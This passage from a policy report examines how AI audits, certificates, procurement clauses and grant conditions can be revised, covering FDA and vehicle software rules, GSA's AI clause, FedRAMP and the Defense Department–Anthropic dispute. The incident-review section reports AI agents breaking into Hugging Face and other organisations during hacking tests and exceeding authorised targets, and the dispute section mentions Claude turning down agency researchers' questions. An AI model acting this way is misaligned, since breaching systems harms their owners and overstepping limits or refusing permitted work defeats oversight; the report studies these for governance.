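AIUC declares its commercial interest in third-party assurance and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or test methods could spread false confidence. The insurance paper also discloses a conflict of interest, stating that three authors, including Trout, work for AIUC, although its author list gives four people that affiliation. Other authors work for insurers and brokers that could sell the policies. Eleven of the paper's authors also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, so the two papers' agreement on frequent reassessment is not independent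 support for it.

#### The evidence from cyber insurance

The case for frequent monitoring rests partly on cyber insurance, where insurers moved from yearly questionnaires to continuous scans of their customers' systems. Trout and colleagues report that the best quarter of cyber insurers consistently paid out much less of their premium income in claims than the market average. But the paper defines the best quarter by its low claims, so that group was bound to pay out less than average. The size of the difference might reflect better monitoring, luck or safer customers.

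The paper's more useful figures come from a survey of German businesses, in which cyber losses at insured firms rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by about 250%. Insurance may have led firms to improve their security, but careful firms may also have been more likely to buy it, and insurers may have turned the riskiest firms away. Many scholars doubt that cyber insurers improve security at all, as noted in the paper. For AI, the best evidence would come from comparing losses at similar companies on quarterly and yearly schedules, but AIUC-1 is too new to have much of a record.

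### Medical devices and cars

Regulators of physical products have had to deal with software that changes after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer seek approval for future changes through a *predetermined change control plan*. Congress explicitly authorized these plans in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI devices two years later.

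A plan has three parts:

1. A description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A protocol that explains how it will develop and test each change, and what results the change must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will control the risks.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol and records the results. Under the FDA's ordinary rules, a significant change outside the plan needs a new application. For example, a plan for software that detects tumours might allow retraining on scans from new hospitals if accuracy stays above a stated level. It could not allow the software to become a tool for choosing treatments, because the device must keep its intended use.

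UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, covers software updates to cars and other vehicles. An approval authority first examines the manufacturer's *software update management system*, its procedure for developing, checking and recording updates. The resulting certificate lasts up to three years. For each later update, the manufacturer must work out whether it affects any part of the vehicle that needed official approval. An update to the music player can normally go ahead without the authority's involvement, but if an update changes the approved braking system, the manufacturer may need to have the approval extended before releasing the update.

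The manufacturer can also give approved software an identification number that inspectors read from the vehicle, which helps them check that the car's software is the version on record. Auditors of AI models need something similar, because a company could have one version examined and serve customers another. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AAL-2 auditors develop statistical signatures for this purpose.

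| | FDA change control plan | UN Regulation No. 156 |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulator approves first | A list of future changes and the tests for them | The manufacturer's procedure for handling updates |
| Who judges an ordinary update | The manufacturer, by the approved tests | The manufacturer, by its certified procedure |
| When the regulator returns | When a change falls outside the plan and is significant | When an update affects an approved part, and when the certificate expires |
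| Main weakness for AI agents | Nobody can list every useful change in advance | The manufacturer may misjudge what an update affects |

The American plan suits changes that a company can predict, such as retraining the booking agent on a new style of referral letter. The vehicle rule works better for unexpected updates, but it relies on engineers being able to trace their effects. Car makers can often do this, for example by showing that the music player has no connection to the brakes, but AI developers can't easily show that new weights (the numbers a model learns in training) affect only one of the model's abilities.

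Neither scheme deals fully with an outdated test. If a better way to measure tumour detection appeared after the FDA had authorised a plan, the manufacturer could still test new versions of its software with the old protocol, and would generally need a new application to change it. A plan for an AI agent could avoid this by expiring after a year or by letting the certifier replace the test. The technical tests for vehicles are in other UN regulations, and amended versions usually apply to new vehicle types before existing ones.

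The EU's AI Act borrows the idea of advance approval and applies it to high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes that the provider specified at the first conformity assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so a company could improve such a system within stated limits without another assessment.

### One model with three changes

Suppose a developer's model passes an audit on 1 January. On 1 March the developer gives it new instructions for answering users. On 1 June the developer adds tools that let the model change a hospital's scanner calendar, and on 1 August it replaces the model's weights. The developer releases each change immediately.

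A full audit costs $300,000, the bottom of the range for AAL-1, and takes six weeks. The other prices and times are invented. Under the material-change rule, the certifier reviews the March change in one week for $15,000, the June change in three weeks for $120,000 and the August change in five weeks for $240,000. A quarterly scheme instead re-tests the model on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October, for $60,000 each time.

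| Rule | Weeks in which users have an unexamined change | Status of the certificate in those weeks | Cost for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed yearly certificate | 44 | Valid | $300,000 |
| Version-bound certificate, with a full audit after each change | 18 | Lapsed | $1,200,000 |
| Material-change rule | 9 | Suspended for the affected findings | $675,000 |
| Yearly audit with quarterly re-tests | 17 | Valid | $480,000 |

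From 1 March, the model in use is no longer the one the auditor examined, and by August she has examined neither its weights nor its tools. The fixed certificate still formally covers everything in December. The developer saves money because its customers bear the risk of any problems she would have found.

The version-bound certificate is the easiest to interpret, since it covers only the January version. If the developer declined to pay for more audits, its certificate would be valid for just two months. It could instead hold back each change until the audit was complete, so that its customers never used an unaudited version. That might be sensible for the new tools, but it would be dangerous if the change repaired a security fault. A version-bound rule needs an exception for urgent repairs, with an audit soon afterwards. The rule is also unworkable for a developer that changes its model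 every week, because each version would be out of date before its six-week audit ended.

Under the material-change rule, findings that a change doesn't affect stay valid. A short test may be enough if the March instructions only make the model more polite, but if they require it to put urgent patients first, the finding about correct bookings lapses until the certifier has tested the new priorities. In June the certifier has to examine the tools, permissions and logs. The new weights in August put every finding about the model's behaviour in doubt, but findings about who approves releases and how staff report incidents can remain valid.

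AIUC prefers this kind of targeted reassessment when a company can show which parts of the system a change leaves unaffected. That is hard to show for the June tools, because a model that answers safely in writing may behave differently once it can act. In August, the developer also has $240,000 at stake in whether it can describe the new weights as a routine update. The certifier should therefore decide which changes are minor, or at least check a sample of those the developer has called minor.

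With quarterly re-tests, users are exposed to unexamined changes for much less time than under the fixed certificate, at a moderate extra cost. However, a performance test covers less than an audit. The July test might show that the model used its new tools correctly without revealing that too many employees could change its permissions. A developer could combine regular tests for small changes with an immediate review for new tools or weights.

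If researchers discredited the January test in September, its findings would still stand under the fixed certificate, the version-bound certificate and the material-change rule, because the model had not changed. The October re-test could use a better method. The other rules would give the same protection only if the certificate named its test methods among its conditions.

### When an incident should trigger a review

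In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests dating back to April. METR then investigated the OpenAI agents' behaviour, and Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations. In September, OpenAI published results for GPT-6 Astra that included a test of whether the model went beyond its authorised target.

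The agents' attack on Hugging Face would not have affected a certificate tied to a product version, or triggered a review under a rule limited to product changes. It happened during a test, not while a customer was using the agents, and a break-in doesn't alter the version number, settings or tools of a product already on sale. Brundage and colleagues and AIUC both include incidents among the events that should lead to a review, but someone still has to decide which findings the incident puts in doubt.

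For OpenAI, the most obvious finding to reconsider would be any that said its test environments could contain its agents. An auditor should also reconsider findings about whether the models respect limits, including findings about models already on sale that are closely related to those in the test. A finding about how the company stores customers' payment details could stand unless the investigation revealed a wider security problem. Withdrawing every finding would punish the company more visibly, but it would also remove accurate information that customers still needed.

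Other companies' certificates might need review too. If a second developer ran its tests in a similar environment, the break-in would be evidence that its containment was also weak, even though its own agents had attacked nobody. A certifier that waited for each client to report an incident would miss this. To catch it, the certifier would need a list of the assumptions its clients shared, much as a car maker needs to know which models contain a faulty part.

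A review triggered by an incident can also start late, because somebody has to notice the incident first. Anthropic's breaches went back to April, but the public didn't learn of them until the end of July, so findings about containment might have looked sound for more than three months. Continuous monitoring could shorten that period. So could requiring companies to report incidents to the certifier within days, as long as they didn't expect to lose the whole certificate whenever they reported one.

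The review may also have to wait. To find out whether a model still attacks outside systems, an auditor may need to run the kind of test in which the original attack happened. Anthropic had good reason to stop its external cyber evaluations until it could run them safely, but while they were stopped, nobody could use them to renew a finding. A certifier in this position should suspend the affected findings immediately, check the containment, and only then repeat the test of the model. It should also set a deadline for the suspension, which could otherwise leave customers unsure for months whether to keep using the product.

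## How procurement and funding rules are revised

When a certifier suspends a finding about the booking agent, the hospital can demand a new test only if its contract entitles it to one. Buyers write many of their own terms, so they could in principle change them faster than a legislature changes laws or a committee changes standards, but the actual speed depends on which document contains the requirement.

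### From policy to renewal

A central government office sets purchasing policy for all agencies. A purchasing agency turns the policy into a *standard clause*, wording that it puts in every contract of a certain kind. For each purchase, officials add *tender criteria* for comparing bids, then sign a contract with the winner. American agencies often sign for a short first period and keep *options*, or rights to extend the contract later.

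| Document | Who can change it | When a change reaches an existing contract |
|---|---|---|
| Government-wide policy | A central office | When the agency amends or renews the contract |
| Standard clause | The purchasing agency | When the parties add the new clause to the contract |
| Tender criteria | The officials running the purchase | Never, because they apply only to bidders |
| Signed contract | Buyer and supplier together, unless a clause lets one of them act alone | When the amendment takes effect |
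| Renewal or option | The buyer, who can refuse to extend | On the renewal date |

Officials can rewrite the first three documents within months, but a signed contract can stay the same for years, so a good new policy may have no effect on the AI systems agencies already use.

### The American rules since 2024

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for US federal agencies, issued two memoranda on AI in 2024. M-24-10 (28 March) covered how agencies use AI and set minimum practices for systems that could affect people's safety or rights. M-24-18 (24 September) covered how agencies buy AI. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler, 2025) calls such texts "intermediate instruments" because they turn broad principles into procedures that agencies can follow.

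On 3 April 2025, under a new president, OMB replaced its earlier memoranda with M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. M-24-18, the earlier memorandum on buying, had begun to apply to new tenders only 11 days before, on 23 March. PolicyRisk's *OMB Memo M-25-21* (2026) describes a shift in emphasis from governing risk to removing barriers to adoption. The new memoranda kept some safeguards. For example, under M-25-22, agencies should consider requiring new disclosures when a vendor adds new AI features during a contract.

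On 11 December 2025, OMB issued M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, to carry out an executive order that President Trump had signed in July, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The memorandum requires every new tender for a large language model to include contract terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or system, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. Agencies can also ask for test results, but the memorandum does not prescribe a test.

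Under M-26-04, agencies should also amend contracts they have already signed where practicable, and at the latest before they use an option to extend. A contract with yearly options would therefore get the new terms within about a year, but a five-year contract without options might never get them. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise. This limit is stricter than the one on the European Commission's powers under the AI Act, which renew automatically if nobody objects.

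#### The GSA contract clause

In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), the main federal purchasing agency, developed a standard clause for AI contracts. It published drafts on 6 March and 17 June and issued the final text on 28 September. The clause took effect on 19 October. The comparison below draws on three law-firm analyses from Mondaq (all 2026), *AI For Government*, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* and *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements*, and on a FedScoop news report, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

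| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | All "AI capabilities" | Language models that process government data | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data directly |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Contractors must favour American models | Contractors must favour American systems |
| Neutrality | A ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" | Detailed duties, including a ban on adding partisan bias | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
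| Suspension by the government | For noncompliance | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Costs of removing the AI after termination for cause | Contractor pays reasonable costs | Contractor pays up to a cap | Contractor pays up to 25% of the affected order |

The final clause gives the government the right to run automated assessments of bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", but doesn't specify a benchmark. If researchers published a better test of booking agents, an agency could run it the same week without amending the contract. However, the contractor can't know in advance what the government will measure.

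An agency would also have some of the evidence it needed. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that if a system works in several steps, the contractor must provide a summary of the steps it records and an audit trail. In the invented hospital case, the better method was delayed partly because the company had never agreed to keep logs. A federal hospital that bought an agent under this clause would have at least a summary from the first day.

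Contractors must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or worsens the model's performance. They judge for themselves whether a change does this, so a company that added a tool for cancelling scans might sincerely regard it as an improvement and report nothing.

GSA moved quickly because it issued the clause as a *class deviation*, a departure from its own regulations that can take effect before formal rulemaking. The clause will remain in force until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a regulation after public comment, and GSA has given no dates for that process. GSA plans to use a *mass modification*, the same amendment for many contractors at once, to add the clause to the Federal Supply Schedule, a set of long-term contracts through which many agencies order. Officials can choose whether to add it to other existing contracts. GSA (2026) allows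 this "with appropriate consideration", meaning the supplier should normally get something of value in return.

OMB's policy, M-26-04, still requires contract terms on ideological neutrality, but the final clause keeps mainly the wording on accuracy. Agencies may have to add their own neutrality terms, which would again leave suppliers facing different wording from different buyers.

### FedRAMP 20x

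The GSA clause generally requires government data to stay on agreed premises or in cloud services authorised by FedRAMP, the federal programme that checks cloud security. An AI company may therefore need this authorisation before agencies can use its product. Under the older route, called Rev5, the company writes long descriptions of its security controls and officials review them. FedRAMP 20x, launched in 2025, is meant to replace much of this paperwork with evidence that software collects continuously.

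A cloud company on the new route reports against Key Security Indicators. *FedRAMP News 2026* (2026), a page from Knox Systems, which sells FedRAMP services, counts 56 indicators for low-risk systems and 61 for moderate-risk ones. An automated check can show whether anyone who left last week can still log in, while a written description might state only that the company removes former employees' access.

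When OMB called for reform in July 2024, FedRAMP authorisations took over a year on average. By August 2025 they took about five weeks, and the programme had completed 114 that fiscal year, more than double the previous year's number, according to GSA (2025). But only four of the newly authorised services had come through the 20x pilot. FedRAMP (2025) explains that it had moved nearly its entire staff onto the backlog in the older Rev5 process and cut final reviews to under 30 days. The improvement is therefore mostly evidence for putting more people on the old process. FedRAMP does not appear to have published an average time for 20x. The published times also leave out the months a company may spend preparing to submit.

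The 20x pilot had mixed results. Its first phase ended in September 2025 with 12 authorisations from 26 submissions, according to Knox Systems' *FedRAMP 20x Pilot* (2026). FedRAMP let participants decide how to present their evidence, and its *20x Phase 1 Recap* found that their approaches ranged from extremely good to "terribly confusing". The second phase was due to end on 31 March 2026 but was still running in late May, after a government shutdown delayed the programme. 20x has since become a regular route alongside Rev5. In *FedRAMP 20x*, A-LIGN expects the programme to stop accepting new Rev5 applications in a later phase.

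For AI contracts, continuous evidence suits facts that software can check, such as which model version is running or whether an appointment-booking agent has permission to delete calendar entries. It would not show whether the agent books patients into the right slots. Indicators can also go out of date, and a company could then report perfect results every hour on a measure that no longer matters.

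### California, the EU and the UK

Governor Newsom signed California's *Executive Order N-5-26* on 30 March 2026. It gave two state departments until 28 July to recommend new certifications for companies that want state contracts. The companies themselves, not a third party, would attest to and explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights. The order did not itself change any contract clauses, and any new requirement must fit existing procurement law.

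The EU's model contractual clauses for AI are ready-made terms that a public buyer can attach to a contract. A network of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission published the current main version in March 2025. It has a full set of clauses for high-risk systems and a lighter set for others. The clauses are voluntary, so the network can publish a new version without a vote in any parliament. A city that has signed a contract with the 2025 wording keeps that wording until it and the supplier agree to change it.

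British guidance also leaves most of the choice to the buyer. The *AI Playbook for the UK Government*, from February 2025, includes advice on buying AI. PPN 017, a Cabinet Office policy note from the same month, suggests questions public buyers can ask bidders about their use of AI. Officials can revise either text quickly, but a supplier has to follow it only if the buyer puts it into the tender or contract.

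| Text | Binding on suppliers? | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| GSA clause | Yes, in contracts that include it | GSA can amend or withdraw it; a permanent regulation needs public comment |
| California N-5-26 | Not by itself | The governor can issue a new order; new certifications need further action |
| EU model clauses | Only if buyer and supplier adopt them | The network publishes a new version |
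| UK guidance | Only through the tender or contract | The government publishes a new version |

European and British law also limits changes after signing, because a large change might have attracted other bidders if it had been in the original tender. The EU's 2014 procurement directive lets a buyer amend a contract without a new tender if the original documents contained a clear, precise and unequivocal review clause. Other exceptions exist, but this is the safest for a buyer who expects tests to change. The UK's Procurement Act 2023 similarly allows changes that the contract unambiguously provided for. A buyer who relies on these provisions has to write the terms for changing tests into the contract before knowing what the new tests will be.

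### A test that fails in the second year

Suppose a hospital signs a five-year contract for a booking agent in January 2027. The contract specifies the 500-letter test. An assessor runs it every December for $20,000, which the supplier pays out of the contract price. In July 2028 researchers show that the test misses cancelled scans. A better test, which uses the agent's logs, costs $70,000 a year, plus $150,000 once to build the logging system. The standards body adopts the better test in a new edition in July 2030. All these figures are invented.

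Four yearly tests remain when the old method fails. A *fixed-edition clause* keeps the edition named in 2027, while a *latest-edition clause* adopts each new edition. These are the contract versions of dated and undated references. A *negotiated-change clause* requires both sides to agree on a replacement when there is good evidence against the test. This example assumes that the negotiated-change clause also splits the extra cost equally, and that the parties agree in time for the December 2028 test.

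| Clause | Remaining tests that use the better method | Extra cost | Who pays it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed edition | 0 of 4 | None | Nobody |
| Latest edition | 2 of 4 | $250,000 | The supplier |
| Negotiated change | 4 of 4 | $350,000 | $175,000 each |

Under the fixed-edition clause, the supplier spends $80,000 of the hospital's money on four tests that can't detect the problem. This leaves the hospital at risk of a lawsuit and patients at risk of a missed scan. If the hospital asks for the better test, the supplier can charge whatever it wants.

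Under the latest-edition clause, the hospital's protection depends on how quickly the standards body publishes new editions. The supplier pays for the change when a new edition arrives, but a careful supplier would have raised its bid to cover this. If it thought such a change was as likely as not, it might have added $125,000 to its price. The hospital would then have paid that amount even if the test had never failed. The hospital would also have to accept a new edition that was weaker than the old one.

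The negotiated-change clause costs the most in total but the least per useful test, $87,500 compared with $125,000, because the logging system is in use for longer. It can fail completely if the supplier disputes the research, or agrees in principle but argues about the price until 2031. The clause therefore needs a deadline and a consequence for missing it, such as a decision by an independent expert or a right to end the contract.

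The hospital could also have signed for two years, with three options to extend by a year each. It could then have refused to extend in December 2028 unless the supplier accepted the new test. The supplier would probably have charged more for the shorter commitment, and the threat not to extend would have been weak if no other company sold a suitable agent.

### Whether buyers can move faster than legislators

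California's order describes public procurement as "one of the most powerful tools available to governments" for shaping markets. The argument for using it to keep safety rules current runs roughly as follows:

1. A buyer can change what it asks for without passing a law.
2. Suppliers that want the contract will meet the new requirement.
3. Many suppliers sell the same product to everyone, so other customers benefit too.
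4. Better safety practices therefore spread faster through purchases than through legislation.

The first step has some support. GSA took 227 days to get from its March draft to a clause in force, while the EU took 1,246 days to get from its request for AI standards to the citation of the first one. This comparison overstates GSA's advantage, because its clause contains no technical method and GSA therefore avoided the hardest part of the standards committee's work. The third step is less certain, because a supplier can make a special version for the government, as Anthropic did with ClaudeGov, and leave its ordinary product unchanged.

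#### Expertise

A buyer can make use of a right to run any test only if it has staff who can choose one. M-26-04 relies largely on documents that vendors write about their own models. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The problem is worse when an agency buys through a reseller because, as OMB acknowledges, the information available then depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate.

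Governments can share expertise among agencies instead of hiring it in each one. NIST's agreement with GSA is one example, although the testing centre's budget is too small to cover every product agencies want to buy. Hospitals and city governments outside the arrangement would still need to find help elsewhere.

#### Small suppliers

Industry groups argue that demanding clauses shrink the market. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), which represents federal contractors, told GSA that unnecessary burdens can drive companies away and leave the government less secure. PSC (2026), another contractors' association, asked for a phased timetable and warned of disproportionate compliance burdens. Both groups represent companies that would have to pay for compliance, but the concern is reasonable. *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (The Legal 500, 2026) points out that a contractor that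 builds an application on another company's model must meet the clause even if it doesn't control the model. A ten-person firm would struggle to make a large developer disclose a model change within days.

GSA did respond to such comments. Nvidia had argued that obligations should depend on who handles the data rather than who made the model, and the final clause binds subcontractors only if they handle government data. That change also helps small firms, though a large company had the resources to argue for it. More frequent revisions would put small firms at a greater disadvantage, because each round of comments requires staff with time to read the draft.

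#### Changes of government

A purchasing rule that officials can change quickly can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. M-24-10 was replaced after just over a year. When the replacement appeared, the federal official Greg Barbaccia blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for slow adoption, according to the White House (2025). That may be a good reason to change a rule, but it did not come from new findings about how to test AI. A supplier that builds its compliance work around one administration's principles may have to start again after the next election, so it might reasonably do as little of that work as possible.

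Supporters can reply that voters choose governments partly to decide what public money buys. This argument is persuasive for questions of value, such as how a model should discuss politics, but less so for questions of method, such as how many times to run a test. M-26-04 partly reflects this difference, since it does not govern agencies' work on general methods and standards for measuring AI. NIST can therefore keep improving a test while OMB changes the policy that refers to it.

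### The Defense Department and Anthropic

In 2026 a dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic tested how far a government buyer can go when a supplier refuses its terms. The Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). Anthropic signed a $200 million contract in July 2025 (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). In later negotiations, Anthropic sought assurances that the Department would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

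After the talks failed, the President and the Secretary of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 27 February and 3 March 2026. They told all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

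Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws, and the courts reached different results. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic. The law in that case concerned the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a system, and the judge called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation two to one. That law covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that the government didn't have to show bad intent, though the dissenting judge thought it did.

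The government's case is about reliability and authority. The appeals court relied on two incidents, one in which Claude turned down questions from an agency's researchers and another in which Anthropic objected, under its terms of use, to a possible operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the Department of War's concern that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during a military operation. In a brief supporting the government, summarised in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the President and the public. It considers a vendor that can withhold access or set conditions on it a risk, even if the vendor intends no harm.

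Anthropic argues that the government punished it for its views and that any contractor could be next. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov after deployment. The court relied instead on Anthropic's role in training the model and the company's theoretical ability to send updates. The firm asks whether a logistics company that refused to send employees into a war zone without protection would also be a supply-chain risk. It adds that Anthropic later resolved the problems with the earlier refusals.

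The Department objected to Anthropic's limits on use, not just to the risk that Anthropic might change its terms in the middle of an operation. If that risk had been its only concern, a fixed list of forbidden uses could have helped both sides. A negotiated-change clause can't settle a dispute like this, because neither side regards the other's position as a technical mistake.

The dispute supports the claim that buyers can act fast. The Department excluded a supplier within days of failed talks, while the courts took six months or more to rule. The dispute also shows that a buyer can remove a safeguard as easily as add one. Other developers now have a commercial reason to drop similar limits from their terms. A buyer that dislikes a supplier's terms can normally buy elsewhere, and the supplier loses one customer. The designation goes further by restricting what other contractors may use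 in their work for the Department.

The disagreement also appeared in civilian purchasing. GSA's March draft would have given the government an irrevocable licence for any lawful purpose and stopped contractors from refusing tasks under their own policies. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) places this draft in the context of the dispute, but GSA had circulated an earlier version in January, so the dispute can't explain the whole clause. After industry objected, GSA pulled back from the broad licence in its June draft. California responded through its own purchasing rules. Under N-5-26, the state's security chief reviews new federal designations. If one seems improper, the state will issue guidance so that its departments can keep buying from the company.

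On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would grant it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, contractors must check whether their defence contracts restrict Anthropic's products, even though Anthropic won in California.

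### Conditions on grants and computing time

A research funder can influence safety when it chooses projects, sets the terms of a grant and decides whether to continue paying, but it doesn't receive a product that it can test and send back. The EU's Horizon Europe programme has used its choice of projects. It has told researchers who plan to develop AI to show in their applications that their systems will be technically robust, and reviewers have scored this as part of a project's scientific excellence. Since the application forms name no test, reviewers can apply the current state of the art. Once the grant begins, however, the researchers' duties depend on what they promised in the application.

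Concern about AI can lead to new funding conditions, as it did with a US rule on synthetic DNA. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for a framework for screening purchases of synthetic DNA, partly because AI might make it easier to misuse. The White House published the framework in April 2024. From spring 2025, researchers with federal life-science funding were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened their orders and customers. In May 2025, soon after this condition was due to apply, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The OMB memoranda were also reopened after a change of government.

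Grants can last as long as purchasing contracts, but some funders can update the terms partway through. The US National Institutes of Health divides multi-year grants into yearly budget periods, and each new edition of its general grant policy applies to periods that begin after the edition takes effect. A scientist with a five-year grant can therefore come under new rules in the third year without renegotiating it. If an AI funder used the same system for evaluation duties, a test that had proved inadequate would usually remain in a grant for no more than a year after the funder changed its policy. Unless the funder added money, the scientist might then have to pay for a more expensive test from a budget that reviewers approved before that test existed.

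Public computing programmes can change their conditions at least as often, because they usually award computing time for a year or less. The National AI Research Resource pilot, which gives American researchers access to computing power and data, opened in January 2024 with a call for projects on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The call favoured safety research but didn't by itself require every later user to run a safety test. A programme could add that requirement in its next round of applications and ask for the results before granting more time. This would mostly affect academics who can't afford large computers, and would have almost no effect on companies that train the most advanced models without public computing time.

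## What older audit and certification regimes show

A yearly grant renewal lets a funder change the grant's terms, but it doesn't provide evidence about what the new terms should be. Some older regulators use *planned adaptation*, which means writing a rule that provides from the start for gathering evidence about its effects and for revising it based on that evidence.

### Five programmes out of 32

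McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, searched the US federal government for rules of this kind, mostly in health, safety and environmental regulation. They collected 32 initiatives that reportedly revised existing rules, drawing on an earlier legal survey and suggestions from officials and lawyers. To qualify, an initiative needed a prior commitment to re-examine the policy from scratch and a systematic effort to gather new facts for the review.

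Only five initiatives qualified. McCray and colleagues excluded more than half of the candidates because they couldn't confirm that an agency had carried out the initiative and changed anything substantial. Six of the excluded initiatives were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Some agencies had changed rules without gathering evidence. The highway safety agency had published studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which a study had led it to adjust one.

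| Programme | Who gathers the evidence | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Air pollution limits | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) researchers, checked by outside scientists | The EPA's policy officials and its head |
| Aviation safety | The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents | The Federal Aviation Administration |
| Drug safety | Doctors who report bad reactions after a drug goes on sale | The Food and Drug Administration |
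| Human nutrition | Panels of university scientists | Agencies that set food labels and dietary advice |
| Animal nutrition | Panels of scientists | State governments that regulate feed |

All five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide whether to change the rule. Pressure to separate them usually came from outside the agency. After cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10s in 1974, critics accused the manufacturer, the aviation regulator and the White House of resisting the Safety Board's recommendations. Congress then made the Board independent. It has since issued more than 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the authorities have carried out over 80% of them.

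Reviews can change what a rule measures, as they did in the air pollution programme. Early limits on soot and dust covered all particles suspended in the air. When studies linked smaller particles more strongly to disease, the EPA switched to particles under 10 micrometres, and later added limits for those under 2.5. A regulator that relied on counting correct bookings would likewise need to change what it measures rather than raise the pass mark.

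Congress required the EPA to review each limit every five years, but the agency has often missed its deadlines, and several reviews began only after lawsuits and court orders. The nutrition panels used to review human allowances about every five years, but their core funding ended in 1995, and later reviews had to wait until somebody assembled a group of sponsors.

McCray and colleagues suggest several reasons why planned adaptation is rare. Agencies have little money for re-examining old rules, fear looking indecisive, and find it harder to enforce a rule that may soon change. Companies may prefer a bad but stable rule to a better one that disrupts their plans. However, few people pay for evidence about a decision that nobody plans to reopen, and a scheduled review gives researchers and funders a reason to study the rule.

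The 32 initiatives were not a random sample, so five out of 32 doesn't indicate how common planned adaptation is. McCray and colleagues also didn't compare the five programmes with similar ones that lacked reviews. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) reports on a 2016 conference that applied the idea to natural hazards, self-driving cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine. Two of the survey's three authors sat on the conference's scientific committee, so the conference shows that interest had spread but adds little independent evidence. Individual certification and audit regimes show in more detail where revision succeeds or stalls.

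### Forced password changes

Many organisations used to make staff choose a new password every 60 or 90 days so that a stolen one would soon stop working. But people tend to make small, predictable changes, such as replacing a 1 with a 2. In 2010, researchers at the University of North Carolina studied more than 7,700 old accounts whose owners had been forced to change passwords. With one of a user's earlier passwords and a stolen file of encrypted passwords, they could work out 41% of the later passwords within seconds.

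NIST advised against routine changes in its 2017 guidelines on digital identity. Organisations should instead require a new password when there is evidence that somebody has stolen the old one. Other documents took years to follow:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | NIST advises against routine password changes. |
| May 2018 | A minor new edition of the payment-card standard keeps its 90-day rule. |
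| May 2019 | Microsoft drops password expiry from its recommended security settings for Windows. |
| September 2020 | NIST removes maximum password lifetimes from the password rules in its catalogue of security controls. |
| March 2022 | Version 4.0 of the payment-card standard offers an alternative to the 90-day rule. |
| March 2024 | The previous edition of the payment-card standard retires. |

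NIST's own catalogue, which auditors use to check federal systems, kept the old rule for 39 months after NIST had advised against it, because the catalogue and the advice had separate revision schedules.

The payment-card standard, PCI DSS, applies to shops and payment companies through their contracts with banks and card networks. The standard took 57 months to offer an alternative to its 90-day rule, and companies could still be assessed against the old edition for another two years. An assessor could accept a substitute safeguard if a company documented why it couldn't meet the rule, but wanting to follow NIST's newer advice didn't qualify as a reason, so a company could fail an audit for adopting the better practice.

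Even version 4.0 kept a form of the rule. If a password is the only thing protecting an account, the company must either change it every 90 days or continuously analyse the account's security. NIST, meanwhile, made its position stricter in 2025, changing "should not" to "shall not".

The research and NIST's advice worked. The delay arose because copies of the old rule remained in documents that NIST didn't control or that different NIST teams revised at different times. Even a new edition didn't guarantee a new rule. The May 2018 edition came out 11 months after NIST's advice and kept the 90-day limit. These dates don't show how many thefts the old rule caused or the new advice prevented.

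### Cryptographic modules

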